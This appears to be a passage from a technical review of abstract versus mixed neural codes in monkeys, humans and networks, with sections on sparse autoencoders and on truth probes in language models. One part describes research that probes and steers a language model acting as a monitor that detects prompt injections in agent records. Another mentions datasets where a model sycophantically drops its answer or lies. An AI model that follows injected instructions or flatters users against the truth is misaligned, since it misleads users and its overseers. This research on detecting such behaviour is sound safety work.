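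The codes were also mixed. If context, value and action each had a separate axis and nothing else varied, the eight conditions would form the corners of a box, and a linear readout could separate only 7 of the 35 divisions. In the recordings, nearly all 35 could be decoded. The average accuracy over all 35, which Bernardi and colleagues call shattering dimensionality, was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas before the response to the image and 0.88 or 0.89 after it. They also simulated box-shaped codes with the same CCGP for the three variables as the recordings. In all 100 simulations for each area, the average accuracy was lower than in the recordings. The monkeys' codes therefore allowed good transfer for some variables and were mixed enough for many other readouts, like the codes in the middle rows of the table for circles and squares.

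The timing fits the exclusive-or argument. The monkey has to combine the image with the context to choose an action, and prefrontal codes for context became less abstract after the image appeared. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that nonlinear mixing of image and context may explain the change. But the decision happened so quickly that they had too little data to analyse it separately, and the period they analysed after the image appeared also includes time after the decision.

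### Training on many tasks

The outputs an artificial network is trained to produce can determine which features it represents abstractly. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. In the last hidden layer, decoding accuracy averaged 0.96 across all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two equal groups, but CCGP was significantly above chance only for the two splits the network was trained to report.

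Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied how many outputs this takes. They started with five continuous variables and used one network to scramble them into a code with an effective dimension of about 190. Decoders trained on half the range of situations did much worse on the other half. A second network received the scrambled code and learned a number of yes-or-no tasks, each defined by a random flat boundary through the space of the five variables.

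After training on one task, the network's last hidden layer represented little except the answer to that task. After training on more tasks than there were variables, it recovered all five variables in a form that transferred. The table gives the number of tasks needed for a classifier to reach 90% accuracy in the untrained half, and the number needed for a linear readout of a variable's exact value to explain 80% of its variance there.

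| Training tasks | Classifier | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| Unequal numbers of yes and no answers | 9 | 9 |
| Feedback on only one task per example | 11 | 14 |
| Each task applies to only part of the space | 14 | 14 |

The tasks also have to follow the structure of the variables. Johnston and Fusi tried "grid" tasks, which divide the space into cells and randomly assign each cell a yes or no. Exclusive-or is a simple grid task in which two variables are each cut in half and opposite corners get the same answer. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not develop strongly abstract codes. But networks trained on 15 flat-boundary tasks along with more than 45 grid tasks still had a strongly abstract code, with a smaller nonlinear part for the grid tasks. The flat-boundary tasks are correlated because they all depend on the same five variables, so they can share one code,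 but each grid task has little in common with the others and needs its own addition to that code.

A network does not need an abstract code to perform well, so there has to be a reason why training produces one. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, found such a reason for networks with one hidden layer of rectified units. They prove that the parallelism score is exactly 1 whenever training has reached the lowest possible error, including a small penalty on squared weights. Roughly, a product axis would need extra weights without improving any output. The proof assumes that:

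- the required outputs are the features themselves;
- every combination of features is equally common in training;
- the inputs are either unstructured or vary at least as much with the features as in any other way;
- the hidden layer has at least two units per feature.

In this solution each hidden unit responds to one value of one feature, whereas few of the monkeys' neurons responded to a single variable.

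Another proof relies on noise instead of a penalty. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) consider a network that receives repeated noisy observations of a point and must output the probability that the point lies beyond each of several boundaries. Suppose the boundaries are the two axes of a plane, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the network has received one observation. A probability of 84% for the first boundary means the estimated point lies one standard deviation, or 0.2, beyond it. A probability of 31% for the second means the estimated point lies half a standard deviation, or 0.1, short of it. Together, the two probabilities place the estimate at (0.2, −0.1). Any network that outputs them correctly must therefore contain the estimate's coordinates, and if it uses the usual S-shaped output function, a linear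 readout can approximately recover them. Without noise, the correct probabilities would be 0 or 1 and would reveal only the quadrant.

The theorem requires at least as many tasks as dimensions, and the task boundaries must together depend on every dimension. In experiments with two dimensions, linear readouts trained on three quadrants explained 96% of the variance in the fourth, compared with 97% when trained on all four. Recurrent networks trained without noise did not develop the same two-dimensional map, and more noise during training improved transfer.

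Vafidis and colleagues argue that the tasks must constrain the code simultaneously, which would explain why networks that perform one task at a time according to context typically have less abstract codes. The exclusive-or argument suggests a reason for this difference. A network with a single output has to mix object and context before that output, while a network with a separate output for each task can give each output its own weights. In the example with circles and squares, one output could equal s and another −s, without needing a product axis. But something must still select the right output for the context, so separate outputs only move the mixing to a later stage.

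Yang and colleagues calculate how abstract a code becomes when the targets themselves contain some of the product. Let νₓ and ν_y be the values of k² in the inputs and in the targets. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the cosine at the end of training is

(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

If the inputs have no particular structure, νₓ is 1, and the cosine is 0.33 when ν_y is 0.25. Adding layers brings the last hidden layer closer to the targets and raises the cosine to 0.48 with three hidden layers and toward 0.6 in very deep networks. If the targets contain none of the product, the cosine is 1. For networks with rectified units, this result holds in their analysis only when νₓ is at most 1. The proof by Wang and colleagues places much the same condition on the inputs.

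The nonlinear step between layers also affects the code. Yang and colleagues prove that, for two common types of unit, this step never makes positively aligned directions more parallel and generally makes them less so, much as the rectified unit above added a product. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a Google language model, by removing the nonlinear step from the block just before the layer they measured. Directions became more parallel for all 18 concepts tested, such as the change from an English word to its Spanish translation, but decoders' accuracy on new cases rose by only about one percentage point on average.

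### Recordings from other tasks and from people

If depth brings codes closer to what behaviour requires, later brain areas should have more abstract codes than earlier ones. Yang and colleagues found this pattern in existing recordings from macaque V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area. The codes for whether a pictured object was natural and whether it had limbs were both more parallel in the inferior temporal cortex, and decoders transferred better there. However, the comparison covers only two areas and two features.

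*Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization*, a human brain-imaging study, found a code for hidden task states that could support generalisation to new settings. The code was strongest in the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex. In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, people switched rapidly between contexts, each with its own map of relations. Evidence for an abstract map in the medial prefrontal cortex was strongest on trials where the context had just changed. The medial temporal lobe represented both the relevant and the irrelevant map, and the irrelevant one dominated, although it had only a modest influence on behaviour.

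*Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* summarises earlier recordings in which both areas generalised across tasks with the same structure but different sights and movements. The areas also distinguished between rules that applied in very similar surroundings.

Researchers have asked the same question about the meanings of concepts. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Context free and context-dependent conceptual representation in the brain*, used brain imaging to study both context-invariant and context-dependent meaning. Their method, representational similarity analysis, compares how alike the activity patterns for different items are with how alike a given code would make them. For the code with circles and squares, the similarity of two conditions, measured by the dot product, is

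ss′ + cc′ + k²ss′cc′.

At k = 0.5, the last term is only a quarter as large as the first. Such an analysis could therefore make an area look context-free even though its code contains enough of the product for responses to reverse when the context changes.

### Mixing as failure and mixing as resource

A mixed code may reflect incomplete abstraction, in which the network has failed to separate a feature from the situations where it learned it, or the mixture may support flexible behaviour. Johnston and Fusi are closer to the second view, and regard a compromise between abstraction and nonlinear distortion as fundamental to the neural code.

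Bernardi and colleagues found some evidence for the first reading on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. On these trials, CCGP for context, measured before the response to the image, was significantly lower in the hippocampus (by 0.107), the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (0.069) and the anterior cingulate cortex (0.065). Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, but none of these differences was significant. However, the two measures fell by similar amounts in the two prefrontal areas, and the estimates for ordinary decoding were only about a third as precise. The monkeys' representation of context may therefore have been weaker when they made mistakes, rather than less abstract.

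The exclusive-or argument proves that some mixing is necessary when a response must reverse with context, but not that all the mixing in a network serves this purpose. The digit network could separate all 35 divisions although its outputs used only two, and the monkeys' neurons also supported many divisions that the task did not require. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* reports that animals can perform equally well with different strategies, and that the geometry of prefrontal activity can reveal which strategy an animal uses. Good performance alone therefore cannot establish how much mixing a brain needs.

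Mixing all the features would also require a rapidly growing number of axes. A code needs n axes to represent n two-valued features separately, but 2ⁿ − 1 to let a linear readout separate their combinations into any two groups. That is 7 axes for three features and 1,023 for ten. A learner with many features can therefore represent only some of their products, and those it uses should affect its behaviour more than those left over from its inputs or initial weights.

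Removing a mixture of feature and context can test whether it is useful, because removing a useless one would do no harm. In the example with k = 0.5 and the larger noise, removing the product axis would raise transfer from 91% to 98% but reduce reversal to chance. When Flesch and colleagues silenced the single-context units in their artificial network for the tree task, accuracy fell, so that network was using its mixture. The monkey recordings show that mixed codes were present and when they changed, but not which ones the animals used.

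## What sparse autoencoders show about features in language models

In the studies of gating and mixing, the researchers knew which features to look for because they had designed the tasks. Researchers have no such list of features for a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds candidate features without labels, by learning to reconstruct the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

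Single neurons are poor units for studying features because one neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

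An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a code with one number for each unit:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The decoder multiplies each number by a direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions make up the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has dimensions. Researchers call the units of the code latents or features. "Latent" is the safer word, because a latent belongs to the SAE and may not match any feature of the model.

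In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training minimises the average over tokens of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activations to keep most latents at zero. Without the factor |dᵢ|, training could reduce the penalty by pairing small activations with long directions. Many later SAEs omit the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each token (TopK), or an average of k per token across a batch (BatchTopK).

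Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE can use these directions both as encoder weights and as its dictionary. When the first feature occurs alone, the activation x is (1, 0) and the weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The SAE sets the negative sums to zero, which gives the correct code, (1, 0, 0). When the first two features occur together, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives each feature half its correct strength. The method therefore depends on features being rare enough that they seldom occur together.

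Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Templeton and colleagues applied them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 of the latents were active on a token, and these latents explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were not active on any of ten million sampled tokens.

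### Latents that respond across languages and images

Some latents respond to one concept in very different forms. The best-known example from Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reports that it is active on English mentions of the name, on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. It responds more weakly to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby attractions. Templeton and colleagues also found latents that respond to both concrete instances and abstract discussion of a concept, such as code with a security hole and a discussion of security holes.

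A latent shared between languages is good evidence that the model itself shares a direction, because merging unrelated directions doesn't lower an SAE's training loss. Suppose the model had perpendicular directions of length 1 for the bridge in English and in Japanese, both equally common, and the SAE had only one latent for the two. If that latent matched the English direction alone, the average squared error would be 0.5. If it pointed halfway between the two, the error would be the same, but its average activity would be 0.71 instead of 0.5, so the penalty on activity would be larger. The latent's response to pictures is even stronger evidence, because nothing in the SAE's training rewarded it.

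These findings show which inputs activate the latent. They don't show whether increasing it has the same effect on Greek text as on English text, or whether language-specific latents for the bridge exist alongside the shared one. Templeton and colleagues chose their main examples because they were easy to interpret, and did not present them as typical.

### Tokens in context, splitting and absorption

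Other latents are tied to a context. Bricken and colleagues found many that respond to a particular token in a particular kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical prose. They called these "token in context" features and asked whether they were real.

One reason for doubt is that the loss can favor a context-bound latent even when the model's code is context-free. Suppose the model represents "the" by (1, 0) and mathematical prose by (0, 1), and adds them, so that "the" in a proof produces (1, 1). This code is context-free, since "the" contributes the same vector everywhere. An SAE with one latent for each direction must activate both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it also has a latent along (0.71, 0.71), it can reproduce the activation with that latent alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. (These figures ignore a slight shrinkage of all activations that the penalty causes.)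 Fixing the number of active latents creates the same incentive, because the combined latent uses up one of them instead of two.

An SAE can therefore have a latent for a combination of token and context even when the model has no separate axis for the product of the two. It would also have one if the model did have that axis, as in a mixed code, so the latent alone cannot distinguish these cases. A decoder for "the" that is trained on the model's activations outside mathematical text and tested on mathematical text could distinguish them at least in part, because a strong product axis would reduce its accuracy.

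Each combination needs its own entry, so a larger dictionary can include more combinations. This is one reason for feature splitting, in which a latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) gives the example of base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. Two of the three predict more base64 but differ in their predictions about digits, and the third responds to strings that decode to ordinary text. The third is hard to explain only as a way to reduce the penalty, because the SAE could not separate these strings from other base64 unless the model's activations differed between them.

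*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a less visible problem, in which a general latent can fail to activate on certain inputs because a more specific latent already covers them. Suppose a model represents every animal with (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a cow. The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct every activation exactly. In the absorbing dictionary, the cow latent points along (0.71, 0.71) and so includes the animal direction.

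| Token | Activation | Separate latents (animal, cow) | Absorbing latents (animal, cow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an animal | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Another animal | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Cow | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary lowers the penalty on cows from 2λ to 1.41λ and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Unlike the combination of "the" with mathematics, it needs no additional entry, because every cow is an animal and so no latent is needed for cows without the animal part. An ordinary encoder can produce this code if the animal latent has weights (1, −1), so that the cow feature cancels the animal feature, and the cow latent has weights (0, 1.41).

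The animal latent responds only to animals, so someone who examined it might name it "animal". But it does not respond to cows, and if one animal in ten is a cow, it misses 10% of all animals. Deleting it would remove the animal component from dogs and leave cows unchanged. The latent is therefore not context-free, although the model's animal feature is, since the readout (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.5 finds every animal, including cows.

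One remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which nests a small dictionary inside a large one and trains the small one to reconstruct the activations on its own. If the small dictionary here contains only the animal latent, the squared error on a cow is 2 when that latent is inactive and 1 when it is active. The saving of 0.59λ from leaving it inactive outweighs the extra error only if λ is above 1.7.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

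Chance can also affect which dictionary an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. To see how this can happen in the example, suppose that mathematical and legal texts are equally common and contain "the" equally often, and that an SAE has latents for "the", for mathematics and for law, plus one spare latent. It can use the spare latent for "the" in mathematics or for "the" in law, with the same loss either way. The random starting weights determine which one it learns.

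Some latents do recur across runs. Bricken and colleagues found a similar latent for Arabic script in separate runs, and their latents matched across runs much better than neurons did. They took this as a sign that features exist in some sense beyond an individual model, but remained agnostic about whether models are composed of them. Recurring latents are better candidates for features of the model than latents that appear in a single run. But runs that share an objective also share its biases, and in the animal example the objective would favor absorption in every run.

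Sparse autoencoders give stronger evidence for context-free features than for context-bound ones. A latent that responds to one concept in many contexts is hard to obtain unless the model's activations share something across those contexts. A latent that responds only in a narrow context may reflect the model, but it may also result from the sparsity penalty or the size of the dictionary.

### An objective that ignores word order

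The penalty is not the only assumption built into an SAE. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, showed that the objective treats each token as if it were unrelated to the others. Their proof interprets the loss as a statement about probabilities:

1. Minimising the loss is the same as finding the most probable codes given the activations. The squared error corresponds to the probability of the activations given the codes, and the penalty R to the prior, the probability of the codes before anyone has looked at the activations.
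2. The penalty for a whole text is the sum of the penalties for its tokens, λR(z₁) + λR(z₂) + …, where zₜ is the code for token t.
3. The prior is e raised to minus this sum, which equals the product of one identical factor for each token.

A joint probability of this form describes independent variables with the same distribution. The SAE therefore assumes that concepts at one position are unrelated to those at the next, and that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution throughout a text. The reconstruction error is also a sum over tokens, so shuffling all the tokens in the training data would not change the loss.

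Language models violate both assumptions. In two models, the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary from one text to another, rose steadily with position in the text. It hardly changed in artificial data with the same statistics at every position. Neighbouring activations were also strongly related. Projecting an activation onto the space spanned by earlier ones explained up to 80% of its variance when the context was 500 tokens long. Chance accounts for part of this, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the activations in Gemma 2 2B, but the remainder is still large.

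The codes depend on the activations as well as the prior, so they need not be independent even if the prior assumes they are. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how long the signal along a latent's direction stays raised after the latent has been active. In standard SAEs, this signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. Earlier activations also helped correct the SAE's errors on later tokens, but only if they came from the same document. The latents therefore inherit some continuity from the model, but the SAE does not use all of it.

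A fixed limit on the number of active latents can separate points that are close together. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations lie on a smooth surface with at least as many dimensions as the limit allows latents, and the SAE reconstructs them well, then some neighbouring points must have different sets of active latents. For example, the circle of months has one dimension, so the theorem applies to an SAE that allows one active latent at a time. If twelve latents are spaced 30 degrees apart, each covers an arc of 15 degrees on either side. Points at 14 and 16 degrees are almost identical, but they activate different latents. At the 15-degree boundary between them, the squared error is 6.7% of the activation's squared length. Reducing it to 1% would require 32 latents, which would split one smooth feature into 32 narrow ones.

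If two latents can be active at once, four directions at right angles are enough to reproduce the whole circle exactly. The damage therefore depends on how the limit on active latents compares with the dimension, which grows along the text. A limit that is more than sufficient in the opening sentences may be too low several hundred tokens later.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues proposed a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into two parts:

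xₜ = predictable part + novel part.

An attention layer estimates the predictable part by comparing the present activation with all earlier ones and taking a weighted average of their codes. A standard SAE then encodes the remainder. The method requires sparsity and assumes independence over time only for this novel part. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this independence is still an assumption.

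On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. The researchers then split the activations into slow and fast components with equal energy and scored how closely the similarities between tokens in each code matched those in each component, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Code | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
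| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

Standard SAEs thus mix the two components but lean towards the fast one. Grouping a story's tokens by their standard SAE codes mostly put identical words together, such as every "and", while grouping them by their predictable codes put tokens from the same event together. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events.

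Smoothness alone is weak evidence because the method partly builds it in. A plain average over 100 earlier tokens changes by only about 1% at each step, whatever the model is doing. The results of two other tests are harder to explain this way. One test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. In the predictable code, the similarities between subject, verb and object were nearly the same for 50 such sentences as for 50 unambiguous versions ("The sailors man the boat"). In standard SAE codes they differed sharply, and grouping the words by those codes tended to produce the misleading reading.

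The other test used a long random walk on a small graph whose nodes were everyday words such as "apple" and "car". The words' usual meanings are unrelated to which nodes are neighbours, so a model can infer the graph only from the order of the words. The predictable code clearly recovered the graph's layout, while the novel code and the standard SAEs recovered it only in part. Replacing the final token's representation with the predictable code for another node shifted the model's next-word predictions to that node's neighbours for only four of the nine nodes, but no other code allowed such edits. This is limited evidence that the predictable code has an effect on the model.

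The predictable code is not sparse, so it does not provide a short list of latents to name and inspect. In a Llama model, it no longer accounted for most of the activation at a layer about 81% of the way through the network. Lubana and colleagues suggest that later layers discard context that the next prediction doesn't need, so standard SAEs may suit those layers better.

### Temporal, turn-averaged and persistent SAEs

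Three other methods change how an SAE handles a sequence. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) trains some latents to stay similar from one token to the next. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trains SAEs on the average activation over a turn of a conversation. Persistent SAEs (Luo and colleagues) give each latent a memory of adjustable length.

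| Method | Main assumption | What a latent's value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | Meaning changes slowly and syntax quickly | The present token |
| Turn-averaged SAE | Whatever characterises a turn appears in many of its tokens | Every token in the turn |
| Persistent SAE | The signal of each latent fades at its own constant rate | The present token and, with fading weight, earlier ones |

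Among these methods, only the Temporal SAE meets the condition from slow feature analysis that an output may depend only on the present instant.

Temporal SAEs designate 20% of the latents as high-level and require this group to reconstruct the activations unaided, as in a Matryoshka SAE. They then add a contrastive loss. Let z be the high-level code for a token and s the cosine similarity between two codes. For each token the loss includes

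−log [ e^s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σ e^s(zₜ, z′) ],

where z′ runs over the preceding tokens from all the texts in the batch. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 to the same text and 0.1 to the other gives a loss of 0.37. A code that was identical everywhere would give 0.69. The loss therefore rewards codes that stay stable within a text and differ between texts, so the latents cannot satisfy it by never changing.

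Bhalla and colleagues tested Temporal SAEs on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Probes identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better using Temporal SAEs than standard ones, with little loss on parts of speech. The high-level latents held most of the information about subject and question. Steering with these latents also gave a better balance between changing the topic and keeping the text coherent. Strong steering with standard latents often made the model repeat a word, which is expected if those latents are tied to particular tokens.

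However, features that change slowly may represent the context rather than what a word means. When the contrastive loss compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the one just before it, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10 and accuracy on the subject hardly changed. The longer reach thus produced latents that were better for identifying the particular passage, much as slow feature analysis could rank the lighting ahead of the object. These context latents are still useful because they reduce the need for other latents to include context.

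Turn-averaged SAEs go further in the same direction by averaging over all the tokens in a turn. A feature present at strength 1 in all 100 tokens of a turn has an average of 1, while a feature present at that strength in only one token has an average of 0.01. Der and colleagues trained such SAEs on the open language model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using a large set of real conversations. In one turn, the assistant wrongly stated that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged latents included one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles, while the latents of a standard SAE, summed over the turn, covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand to illustrate the contrast, but they also ran larger tests on 2,000 turns with a language model as judge.

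| Test | Turn-averaged SAE | Standard SAE, strongest activation of each latent |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the right turn out of ten from its latents | 73.9% | 95.0% |
| Share of comparisons won for describing the turn more completely | 87.9% | 67.0% |

(The second row averages over comparisons with four other sets of latents, so the figures do not add up to 100%.)

Averaging loses the details that make a turn unique and the order of its tokens. The SAE trained on averages also fails on single tokens, where its squared error was 1.8 times their average squared length, worse than a reconstruction of all zeros. A nested version that reconstructs both averages and single tokens had errors of 0.116 and 0.167 on this scale, close to those of the two specialised SAEs (0.097 and 0.162), but it described whole turns less completely.

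Both approaches decide in advance where slow information belongs, in a fixed group of latents or a fixed stretch of text. Persistent SAEs learn this instead. Each latent has an ordinary sparse activation a and a state h, which follows

h(t) = p h(t − 1) + (1 − p) a(t),

and the decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states. This is Földiák's trace with p in place of 1 − δ, except that training adjusts p separately for each latent. At p = 0.5, a brief activation fades to less than 1% of its initial effect after seven tokens. At p = 0.99, 37% remains after 100.

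Most latents learned short memories, and a few learned long ones. Luo and colleagues compared the slowest 1% and the fastest 50% of latents with the high-level and low-level groups of a Temporal SAE they trained on Gemma 2 2B. In the table, a smaller change means a smoother latent, and the explanation score measures how well a short description of a latent predicts when it is active.

| SAE | Variance explained | Change, slow group | Change, fast group | Explanation score, slow | Explanation score, fast |
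|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Persistent | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

A standard BatchTopK SAE also explained 0.73 of the variance, so the memory did not worsen reconstruction. The comparison of slow groups is uneven because one contains about 160 latents and the other about 3,300. On the smaller Pythia-160M, the high-level latents of the Temporal SAE changed more than the low-level ones (0.18 against 0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues found the opposite with their own SAE (0.09 against 0.17). Assigning latents to a slow group in advance may therefore not reliably make them slow.

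The slow latents are harder to explain individually, but together they track the subject of a text. In passages spliced together from different subjects, a probe identified the current subject almost as well from latents chosen by p alone as from latents chosen using subject labels. The slow latents also became active more often at punctuation and conjunctions, while the fast latents did so more often at nouns.

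Luo and colleagues then tested whether a signal keeps its meaning later in a text. They used records of AI agents that had received either harmless text or a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material such as an email or a web page. Gemma 2 2B processed the records as an outside monitor. As in a test of cross-condition generalization, the researchers trained a probe at the last token of the suspect text and applied it, without retraining, up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast latents and standard SAEs were the most accurate at the start, but their accuracy fell towards chance. Probes on slow latents kept more of their accuracy.

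A state that fades slowly would preserve the signal even if the model had lost it, so this result does not show what the model still represents. An intervention gives better evidence. At each distance, the researchers asked the monitor whether an injection had occurred and pushed its activations along directions taken from the slow latents. These directions had a fairly consistent effect, shifting the answer towards yes at every distance, while directions from standard SAEs had small or opposite effects. However, the agent that had read the injection was a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers did not test its activations.

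## Whether a direction in a language model keeps its meaning across situations

Luo and colleagues trained probes to detect prompt injections, but the probes lost accuracy within a few hundred tokens of the position they were trained on. Researchers can test more broadly how well a direction works outside its training data by studying truth, because they can change the subject, wording and speaker separately and still know which statements are true.

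Most scores below are AUROCs. A probe's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and a probe that scores 0 ranks every false statement above every true one. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a misplaced threshold does not lower it.

### Training on some statements and testing on others

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth probes, which use a model's activations to classify statements as true or false, transfer between subjects. The probes might simply have learned wording that tends to go with true statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by comparing them with a decoder that used only short sequences of words. Both were trained on statements comparing two numbers and tested on Spanish-to-English translations. The published probes had an accuracy of 0.97 in models with 13 and 70 billion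 parameters, while the wording decoder scored 0.49. The activations must therefore have something in common across the two subjects that the wording lacks.

A direction that separates true statements from false ones can reverse when the statements are negated. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Meta's 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on the affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones, which means they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones.

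An earlier model by Bürger and colleagues helps to explain the reversal. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

τg + τp h,

where g is a general truth direction and h is a direction that reverses under negation. This is a mixed code like the one for circles and squares, with truth as the feature and negation as the context. If g and h are perpendicular, the same formula, (1 − k²)/(1 + k²) with k = |h|/|g|, gives the cosine between the steps from false to true in the two kinds of sentence.

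At layer 7, g explained about 0.1 of the truth-related variance and h about 0.38, giving a cosine of −0.58. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, so the cosine is zero. In later layers, g dominates and the probes transfer. Researchers could conclude that the code for truth is reversed, orthogonal or parallel across negation, depending on the layer they chose.

Whether a direction keeps its meaning also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. The probes beat chance on none of the subjects in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found g and h equally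 strong at that layer in the instruction-tuned version, so a later layer might have given a better result.

Other failures persist in later layers. Poulis and colleagues used statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a layer 25 probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. A probe could therefore still detect truth in the longer lists, but not along the direction learned from the short ones. The model can check two cities directly but has to count for longer lists. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain some of the failure.

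Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact rotated the probe's direction by almost 90 degrees. It also improved transfer in some cases. For example, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts alone, but scored 0.96 when the question came before the facts.

Transfer tests cannot show whether the model separates true from false along any direction in the new setting. To test this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on each altered version of their statements. The alterations were typing errors, unusual word order, and translation into French or Spanish. Accuracy still fell as the statements became less like ordinary text. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from a weaker separation of true from false in the activations, which no choice of direction would restore.

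### Separate directions or a shared one

Several studies that find separate directions label the model's own answers as correct or incorrect, rather than labelling statements supplied by the researchers. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) does this for seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, and probes transferred poorly except between similar tasks. Neither a probe trained on six tasks nor the best weighted sum of the six separate probes worked well on the seventh.

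*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even smaller cosines between directions from three benchmarks. No pair had a cosine above 0.31 in any of the five models, and most cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile such results with the evidence for a general direction. They built sets of statements that were true by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction or as ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five types transferred well to the others. Two further sets involved lying:

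- In the sycophancy set, the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.
- In the expectation-inverted set, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements broke the user's expectation and counted as lies.

Probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55 on these two sets, but a single probe trained on all the sets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions as well as specific ones, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement can miss the general ones.

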